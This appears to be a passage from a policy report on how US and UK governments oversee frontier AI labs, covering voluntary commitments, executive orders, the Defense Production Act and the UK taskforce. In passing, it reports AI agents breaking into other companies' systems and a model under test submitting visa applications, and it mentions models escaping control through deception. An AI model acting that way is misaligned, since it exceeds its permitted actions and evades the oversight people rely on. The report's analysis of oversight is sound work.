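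Finally, the companies expected binding rules. They pledged to keep their commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and the White House said it would remind them of their responsibilities and "take decisive action". In October 2023 Biden made part of the information-sharing compulsory through an executive order that imposed a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, but companies now had much less reason to fear that breaking them would lead to stricter rules.

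### Did the companies keep their promises?

To find out, Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They gave a company a point only if its own publications, up to December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Many disagreements came from the vague wording of the commitments.

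The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The overall average is a little misleading for a question about frontier labs, because it includes companies like Adobe and Salesforce that nobody expected a government to seize. The labs that the takeover forecasts were about scored much higher.

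Scores also varied widely between commitments. Watermarking averaged 92%, but many companies earned those points by default because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Red-teaming, the first commitment on the White House's list, averaged only 35%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, and its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in the first count and full marks in the second. Both figures are low for the asset that a hostile state would most want to steal. If Washington had seen these weights in 2023 the way it sees weapons designs, it probably would not have relied on an unmonitored promise to protect them.

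Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly. The other 14 companies had shown no sign of giving officials anything not already public.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Except for the sixth commitment, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a lab has good reasons not to describe its defenses against spies. Some information shared with officials may also be confidential, so the true figures for security and information-sharing could be higher. But the researchers were generous where they found evidence. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of abuse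 material.

The study also has no baseline, which is a bigger problem for judging the White House's method. It can't show what OpenAI would have done without the commitments. The four highest scorers founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, in the same month that they signed, and the researchers suspect that the promises were a better fit for the early signers' business practices. An earlier check was also limited, because it relied on the companies' own accounts. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. They reported progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and rather less on sharing information.

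### Executive Order 14409: thirty days with a new model

The Trump administration returned to voluntary agreements in 2026, when models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to worry security officials. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to trusted partners, including banks and large technology companies.

A draft order would have asked developers to share such models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing by phone a few hours before the May 21 ceremony, according to *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026). He reportedly worried that the order would hold American labs back against Chinese ones. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that voluntary review could "harden into de facto licensing", according to the analysis *Artificial intelligence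 policy* (2026).

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2 with the review window cut to 30 days. Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) judged that the core of the draft, including classified government review of frontier models, had survived. Under the order, a developer may give security agencies early access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The agencies measure those abilities with classified tests, and the developer then decides whether and when to release the model. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The order's 30- and 60-day deadlines for improving cyber defenses apply to federal agencies, not labs.

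Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the order as a continuation of the 2023 commitments with a new focus on cybersecurity and national security. The order is narrower than the commitments, with no equivalent of their promises on bias or climate change, but it is much more specific. In 2023 companies agreed to share "information", which could mean just a phone call. The order concerns access to the model itself, for a stated number of days, before anyone else can buy it. Officials who can run their own tests don't have to rely on the lab's summary of its tests.

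Because of the secrecy, outsiders will find it much harder to do for this order what Wang and colleagues did for the commitments. A lab could stop cooperating without the public ever learning of it, and concern for its reputation would then give it little reason to keep its word.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September 2026 the administration was under more pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Congressional elections were five weeks away. On September 29 Trump had lunch with the industry's leaders and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence"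 being his preferred name for AI of every kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it. (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the last of these as xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab.)

The Accord is under 400 words long, and New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) counts four substantive points in it. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls" against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". They also agreed to monitoring by an internal team, checks by independent auditors and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding"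 and compared it to a constitution.

The text had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies and the president's AI task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

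The deadline for naming an auditor fixes one fault of the 2023 commitments, since anyone will be able to check on New Year's Day whether a company has named one. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies' dated commitments don't include showing the government what the auditors find. Each company also writes its own minimum standards and chooses who will check them.

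### Where the agreements fall on the four levels

| Arrangement | What the government gets | If a lab refuses | Level of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of 2023 | Whatever risk information the lab decides to share | Embarrassment, and possibly a deception case if it misled customers | Visibility, by consent |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days with a model before release | It may release the model anyway | Visibility, by consent |
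| White House Accord | Public evidence of safety teams, auditors and timetables | No stated penalty | Weak visibility, by consent |

The Accord is the hardest to classify. The companies set its rules, and the government cannot forbid anything if they break them, but its standards and audits make it look like a set of conditions. The 30-day review gives the state a deeper view into a lab than the Accord does, although the Accord prompted talk of a constitution and the review did not.

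### Were they voluntary only in name?

A skeptic can argue that no company is free to refuse a president who can investigate it, cancel its contracts or back a harsher law. For that to be true of these agreements, a lab that declined would have to lose about as much as one that broke a statute.

The evidence from 2023 suggests that companies did not see the commitments as orders. Apple did not sign for a year. The companies that did sign gave no public evidence on nearly half of the indicators, and most showed no sign of having told the government anything. Firms that thought they were under orders would probably have done more, or at least tried harder to look as if they had.

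In 2026 Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the White House lunch but did not sign the Accord, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Both were still outside the group that agreed on deadlines in December. According to the same article, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the Accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. His role is a reason to doubt that the agreement was coerced, though the other five signatories may have felt less free than Meta did.

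The skeptic has a better example from October 2026. After a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this "a rare effort" by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders added that delayed notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They named no penalty or law, and the task force did not discuss new rules at its first official meeting that week.

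But the people who issued the warning had powers of their own. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force. Its vice chairs include the chairman of the FTC, who could bring the deception cases described above, and a defense undersecretary, whose department buys AI. The undersecretary is also building the system labs will use to report breaches and hacks. A lab's lawyers therefore have good reason to take a request from these people more seriously than one from a university.

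By late 2026 the labs were agreeing under more pressure than in 2023, but so far that pressure has mostly led them to provide information. The demand that labs fix rogue behavior goes further and would amount to a condition if officials could enforce it.

Sacks's warning about licensing is a forecast that nobody has publicly tested. A clear test would be whether a lab was punished for skipping the 30-day review or releasing a model over the reviewers' objections. The government's temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 shows that it will sometimes hold back a model without a licensing law, and every lab deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" review knows this.

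## What did the Defense Production Act make the labs do?

Under the voluntary commitments of July 2023, each lab decided what to tell the government. On October 30, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made part of that disclosure compulsory under the Defense Production Act. The act contains several separate powers, and Biden used the one that lets officials require information from companies. Applying the act to AI labs could sound like the start of a mobilization because it also lets a president command private industry.

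### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the White House's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing a *dual-use foundation model* and from anyone who had a very large computing cluster.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (also called weights), and useful in many contexts. The model also had to be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it was. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A lab could not avoid the definition by adding safeguards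 to a model.

Developers had to keep the government informed about three things:

- *Training*: what they were doing or planning to do to train such models, and how they protected the training process from spies and hackers.
- *Weights*: who owned and held the finished model's weights, and how they protected them.
- *Tests*: how the model did in red-teaming, and what the company had done about the results.

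The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software attacks, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. They did not have to run these tests, so a lab that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had nothing to report on that subject.

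The rule on model weights had a similar gap. A lab had to describe its protections to officials, who could then judge them. But the order set no minimum standard, so a lab could truthfully report weak security without breaking any rule.

Any individual or organization that owned large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if the owner did not train models.

Labs did not have to wait for the government to respond before training or releasing a model. On the four-level scale, the duty counted as visibility, as the voluntary commitments did, but a lab that refused to answer would now be breaking the law. The act punishes willful refusal with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier lab, but the prison term would presumably matter more to its executives.

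### How much computing is 10²⁶ operations?

Before training a model, nobody can be sure how dangerous its abilities will be, so a definition based on abilities is hard to apply in advance. The order therefore set numerical thresholds, which would apply until the Commerce Department chose its own:

| What | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
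| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Running a token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six in all. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would therefore need

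6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the line. The result depends on how one counts. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and a lab that counted each step as one operation would get half the total and conclude that it had nothing to report. The Commerce Department later closed this loophole in a draft rule by specifying that such a step counts as two.

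The cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 top AI chips of the period, each of which could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they run at 40% of their theoretical speed, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second and would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations.

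A lab with half as many chips would not have to report its cluster, but it would still cross the model threshold if it trained for 58 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. A thousand of these chips could reach it in about three days, so a small company or a well-funded university could cross it.

No model known from 2023 reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4, the largest, used an estimated fifth of that. Almost a year after the order, the Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds for models and clusters.

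Like the July commitments, the duty to report did not apply to existing products. It still affected the leading labs, because it covered companies "demonstrating an intent" to develop a qualifying model, which included any lab planning a training run five times the size of GPT-4's. The threshold is also weak evidence that officials thought models one step beyond GPT-4 might be dangerous enough to watch. Bostrom's nationalization forecast depends on a stronger belief, that superintelligence is near.

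### Separate rules for foreign customers

Section 4.2 also covered foreigners who train large models on computers rented from American cloud companies. For these rules, Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act instead of the Defense Production Act. The emergency powers act lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and the White House cited it in a letter to the Speaker of the House on the day of the order. The emergency, declared in 2015, was over foreign cyberattacks.

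The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a model that could assist in cyberattacks. Until the department chose its own criteria, a model counted as one of these if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster above the threshold. The report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and check the identity of their own customers, including how they paid and which internet addresses they used. The department had proposed a reporting rule by January 2024.

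These rules did not cover an American lab that rented its computers from Microsoft or Google. They are closer to Leung's 2019 forecast that Washington would try to keep AI technology from its adversaries, although recording foreign customers is much milder than refusing to serve them.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90 days ran out, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop qualifying models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the plan at Stanford University. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the survey was meant to give officials key information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies. On January 29, in *Biden-Harris Administration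 Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), the White House said it had used the act "to compel" developers to report.

The act bars officials from publishing the labs' answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defense. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the labs disclosed or whether officials learned anything surprising.

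The Bureau later described this survey as a pilot, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have turned the single survey into regular reporting:

1. Every quarter, a company would email the Bureau if it was training a model above the threshold or acquiring a cluster above it, or planned to do so in the next six months.
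2. The Bureau would send questions about training, weights, tests and any other safety or national security risks. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

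Officials would normally have learned of a large training run months before it began, but the rule could not guarantee a warning. A filing on April 15, for example, had to list everything planned up to October 15. If a lab decided on April 20 to train a model and started on May 1, it could finish by the end of the month on a cluster at the threshold, and it would not have to report the run until July 15. This gap probably mattered little in practice, because labs usually plan such large runs further ahead than that.

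The proposal also raised the connection speed that defined a cluster to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. It left biological models for a separate survey. The Bureau estimated that the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on their reports, roughly the working time of two or three full-time employees.

In its comments on the proposal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for more detail on how the reporting would work, such as whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. It also wanted the government to keep the reports secure and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests.

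### What else the act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War, and modeled it on the emergency laws of the Second World War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), a report for Congress by Neenan and Nicastro, explains that the act originally had seven parts, called titles. They covered nearly the whole economy, including wages, prices, consumer credit and labor disputes. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953, and the other three remain.

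**Title I** lets the president require a company to accept an order that he considers necessary for national defense and to fill it before its other orders. Regulations give companies a few grounds for refusing, but the department in charge can overrule them. A company is not liable if obeying makes it fail another customer. The government uses these powers often. The Defense Department puts a priority rating on almost every eligible contract, and federal agencies used Title I at least 73 times in the first 18 months of the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators.

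Title I also lets the president *allocate* materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them. No president has used this power since the end of the Cold War. It could be the more drastic power for AI, since the government in Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario would use it to monopolize computing power.

**Title III** lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, promise to buy their products or install equipment in their factories. A lab could decline any of these offers.

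**Title VII** includes the power to collect information. Under section 705, officials can send questionnaires, issue subpoenas, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Title VII also lets the president block foreign takeovers of American companies, one of the tools that Hogarth expected governments to use more often on AI startups.

Title II was one of the four titles that lapsed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*, it let the government requisition materials, property and facilities needed for national defense. It was the part of the act closest to what people mean when they forecast that a government will seize a lab.

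| Power | What it could mean for a lab | Level of control | Did Biden's order use it on labs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Title I) | Serving the government before other customers | Direction | No |
| Allocation (Title I) | Losing or gaining access to computing power | Direction | No |
| Requisition (Title II) | Giving up its computers or other property | Ownership | No; Congress let it lapse in 1953 |
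| Financial support (Title III) | Receiving loans, equipment or purchase commitments | None, if the lab is free to refuse | No |
| Information (Title VII) | Answering questions, and possibly admitting inspectors | Visibility | Yes, through a survey |

The act gives the government little power to set conditions on companies. Apart from its power over foreign takeovers, the government can mostly just ask a company questions or tell it whom to serve. The act has no licensing system, which most proposals for regulating frontier AI call for.

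Title I would also fit an AI lab less well than a ventilator factory. It does not apply to employment contracts, so a president could order a lab to deliver a model but could not use the act to make its researchers stay and build it. It is also unclear how far an order to "perform" a service extends to inventing something new. These problems mostly don't arise if the government wants a model that the lab already sells.

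### The steel mills

A president who wanted to seize a lab without a law authorizing it would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court case. In April of that year, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared for the supply of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. In June the Court ruled, six to three, that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power to do this. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike.

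The requisition power was still in force when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952. The Court noted that the Defense Production Act and another law let a president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Its lawyers had called the act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who seized a lab in 2023 would have been in a weaker position than Truman in one respect, because Congress had since removed the requisition power from the act.

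One narrower power of this kind survives in section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets a president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses an order for articles or materials that the armed forces need. Nobody has tested whether the section covers data centers as plants or models as articles. Congress could also pass a new law allowing such seizures, but it would have to compensate the owners for what the government took.

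*Youngstown* is evidence against Musk's 2017 forecast, which assumed that governments do not have to follow ordinary law when they want a company's technology. Truman had a war and a plausible emergency, but he still gave the steel mills back when the Court ruled against him. He had held them for almost eight weeks by then, which did not permanently change who could make steel. Officials in control of an AI lab, however, could copy its model weights in a day. A court could order them to delete the copies, but the lab would have no easy way to check that they had.

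### Did Biden stretch the act too far?

Biden demanded information and seized nothing, but critics argued that even the demand went beyond what Congress had allowed. Ashley Mehra, then a student at Yale Law School, argued this in detail in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). She accepts that section 705 is broad, since it lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". But the information has to be necessary for carrying out the act, which is meant to ensure that the country has the goods and services it needs for its defense. On her reading, a president can't use this power to gather material for regulating an industry.

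Mehra gives several reasons for thinking Biden was doing this. AI was not scarce, since the market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. Earlier presidents had mostly used the act for shortages of physical goods in crises that had begun or were easy to foresee, while many of the dangers of AI were speculative. And the information seemed better suited to writing future rules than to supplying the armed forces.

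She also thought courts might apply the *major questions doctrine*. Under this doctrine, judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute unless Congress clearly granted it. They have mainly used it against agency regulations, but Mehra thought they might extend it to an executive order like this one.

The Bureau replied in the proposed rule that section 705 explicitly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI, and foreign militaries are adopting it too. Officials therefore need to know which companies can build the most capable models, whether the models are reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. The Bureau had also been running similar surveys of industries important to defense for many years.

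The reply is most convincing on training plans and the security of model weights, because the military can hardly rely on a model that a rival has stolen or tampered with.

Mehra's evidence about Biden's purpose is also weaker than it looks. The passages she quotes about bias, labeling and lost jobs come from the opening sections, which set out policy for the whole order. The stated purpose of Section 4.2 is the availability of safe and reliable AI, including "for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". None of the items labs had to report concerned bias or jobs. Even if Mehra is right that compliance might also have delayed some products, 5,000 hours of paperwork a year, spread over some of the richest companies in the world, was a small burden by the standards of the major questions doctrine.

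Her objection is stronger against the reports on tests for dangerous capabilities. Whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a pathogen has little to do with whether the Pentagon can buy good software. The Bureau answered that the results would help officials decide whether the defense industry needed investment to counter such dangers. By that reasoning, the government could survey almost any industry whose products might hurt someone. Open-ended quarterly reports also look more like supervision than a study. No court ruled on either the single survey of 2024 or the permanent system, but the survey would probably have survived a challenge, while the permanent system would have been less likely to.

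Mehra suggested uses of the act that she considered lawful, such as requiring developers to train their models to counter attacks by foreign adversaries. This would tie the act more closely to defense, but the state would also be telling labs what to build. On the scale used here, that is direction, two levels above the reporting duty she thought unlawful.

Critics complained that presidents were stretching the act long before it was applied to AI. Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of national defense, which now includes energy, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. Biden had already used the act to speed up baby formula production. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that under presidents of both parties it has become a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. If so, its use on AI labs in 2023 is weaker evidence of a wartime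 attitude toward AI than the act's name suggests.

### How the duty ended

The Bureau took comments on its proposed rule until October 11, 2024. Less than four weeks later, Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's order, won the presidential election. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The quarterly reports never began, so the 2024 survey is the only reporting the Bureau is known to have required of the labs under Biden's order.

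The revocation ended the reporting duty but left section 705 unchanged. Another president could bring the reports back with a new order, without a vote in Congress. Trump chose voluntary testing instead when he signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, although his administration had threatened earlier that year to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. According to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), he said in September 2026 that the act and existing national security laws already gave the government the power to rein in AI threats. Experts cautioned that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models.

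Most of the act is temporary. Congress has renewed it more than 50 times, sometimes late, and it lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025. As of September 2026, it was due to expire in December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that a few provisions are permanent, including the power to block foreign takeovers. The powers to demand information and issue priority orders are temporary, so a president would lose both if Congress let the act expire.

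## What was the UK Frontier AI Taskforce for?

In 2023 the British government hired researchers to test AI labs' models and asked the labs to allow this, but it did not order them to report anything. The body that employed the researchers was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute, all in just over six months. In that time, its purpose changed from helping Britain build and use AI models to testing models that others had built.

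### From building models to testing them

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced the taskforce on April 24, 2023, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The £100 million was meant to build "'sovereign' national capabilities" in foundation models, the broadly trained models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce would spend it on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. Ministers hoped this would create opportunities for British firms, and they expected the first pilots within six months.

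Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom Announces That It Will Devote £100 Million* (2023) described the announcement as a plan to develop models "meant to rival" ChatGPT, though ministers hadn't quite said so. "Sovereign capability" can mean owning a model or having the computers and staff to adapt someone else's. Neither would have given the state any control over an existing lab, because building a public model would have made the government a competitor and buying AI would have made it a customer.

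In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and got each to agree to let his government test new models before release. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on June 12, Sunak counted the taskforce's £100 million as spending on AI safety and said no other government was spending as much. Ministers had earmarked the same money for infrastructure and procurement seven weeks earlier.

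On June 18 the UK government named Ian Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a "key focus" for the months before an international summit in November, though the taskforce was still supposed to build up British capabilities. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on September 7. In its first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that more capable models could increase the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that a neutral third party had to measure those risks or AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

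Five days later a House of Lords committee asked Hogarth whether the taskforce now dealt with risks rather than opportunities. "No, not at all," he replied, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He called it "a sequencing challenge", with national security risks first. But the taskforce never got to the opportunities. In November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which kept only the research and testing, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Civil servants in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI.

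Cost probably explains much of the change, since testing a model is far cheaper than training one. The committee's chair asked Hogarth whether there would ever be a British sovereign language model. Hogarth said that a frontier model cost about $100 million to train, and wondered whether this was a good use of taxpayers' money when the government could adapt an older open model more cheaply. He called it an open question, but a single training run would have used up most of the taskforce's budget of £100 million (about $127 million), and he expected companies to have billion-dollar computing clusters the following year.

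### The taskforce's resources

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the ministry had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to work there. By September Hogarth had ten people with frontier expertise. He measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience, which rose from three in June to 50 in September and 150 at the end of October. This is an odd measure, since one professor can add decades to it, but the team did grow. He was hiring people who could earn ten times as much in the private sector.

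| | Taskforce in 2023 | Frontier lab in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million (about $127 million) to start with | About $100 million to train one model |
| Pay for researchers | Public-sector salaries | About ten times as much |
| Computing power | Help from the prime minister's data science team, and a planned public supercomputer with thousands of top AI chips | Tens of thousands of top AI chips for one frontier model |

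The lab figures are Hogarth's rough estimates. The supercomputer, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, did not yet exist, and the institute would have to share it with other researchers, although it would get priority. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, said £100 million was "not a lot of money" compared with the around £7 billion a year spent by Britain's main public research funder.

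The taskforce's budget was also too small for the April plan to be the kind of state AI project that Levin and Maas had forecast. They had forecast projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which they put at about $80 billion a year. The taskforce's starting budget was less than a six-hundredth of that.

### What access did the labs promise?

Sunak announced in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. No law required them to. The taskforce was legally part of a ministry and had no powers of its own.

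The promise of "early or priority access" was also vague. "Early" access presumably means access before a model's public release, but "priority" access could mean a better connection to a model already on sale. A lab could therefore arguably keep its promise without giving officials access to an unreleased model.

According to TIME, the government had negotiated this wording with the labs but not the technical details. In the following weeks it asked for the models' weights, which would have let officials run the models on secure government computers and study them more deeply. The labs refused because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from thieves, and giving them to one government would lead others to ask. Officials then realized they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request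 and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

Testing through the labs' own computers created another problem, because a lab's staff could watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behavior and pass. The two sides compromised:

- The labs would not keep logs of the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves.
- The testers would not type classified information into the models.

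Testers therefore had to find out what information a model could provide about dangerous subjects without asking directly about the most sensitive ones. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave the example of asking about a harmless virus. A model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

Official descriptions of the promise kept changing. In September, Hogarth wrote that the companies had already committed to "deep model access". The second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on October 30, described the taskforce as still working with the companies to secure access. A few days later, the institute's founding paper again called it "priority access" and added that the government would "seek" the same for the new institute. Neither of Hogarth's two progress reports mentions the taskforce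 itself testing an unreleased model.

The labs later gave the institute early access to some of their models, but not all. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, one from each lab that Sunak had named. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* recounts that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving it to the institute. Google said that it had shared the model with the institute, evidently after the release. Google's lab is the only one of the three with its headquarters in London, so being based in Britain did not guarantee early access.

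### What did the Bletchley summit settle?

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI to discuss testing. The session's British chair set out the outcomes in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

The participants agreed that testers should examine frontier models for dangerous abilities before and after release, and that governments had an "increasing role" in seeing that outside testing happened. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies as the only judges of whether their models were safe. That fairly describes who was supposed to assess the models, but the companies still decided what to do about the results. None of them promised in the statement to hand over a particular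 model, wait for the tests to finish or fix what the testers found.

Under the agreement, each government's testing role mainly covered models "developed within their countries". For OpenAI and Anthropic, that meant the US government. The statement preserved other governments' right to protect their citizens from models in use on their territory, but gave them no new means of doing so. Meta later took a similar view. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

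According to its founding paper, the British institute was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not declare any model safe. The last of these had a scientific reason as well as a political one. Irving later told TIME that tests can find dangers but are not good enough to rule them out. A law that let labs release only models that had passed such tests would therefore not guarantee that released models were safe, however much power it gave the testers.

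On the four-level scale, all this was visibility by consent.

### Forecasters in government

Hogarth's appointment put one of the pre-2024 forecasters in charge of the UK government's work on frontier AI. In 2018 he had listed nationalization among the tools states might use and asked whether Britain should buy back DeepMind. At the prices he guessed then, the taskforce's £100 million would have bought 0.25% to 2.5% of the company.

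He had become more worried since. In April 2023, two months before his appointment, he published an essay in the Financial Times urging governments to slow the race toward what he called "God-like AI". He raised the idea of confining such work to a single, highly secure facility and outlawing it everywhere else, which would have been far more drastic than anything the taskforce went on to do.

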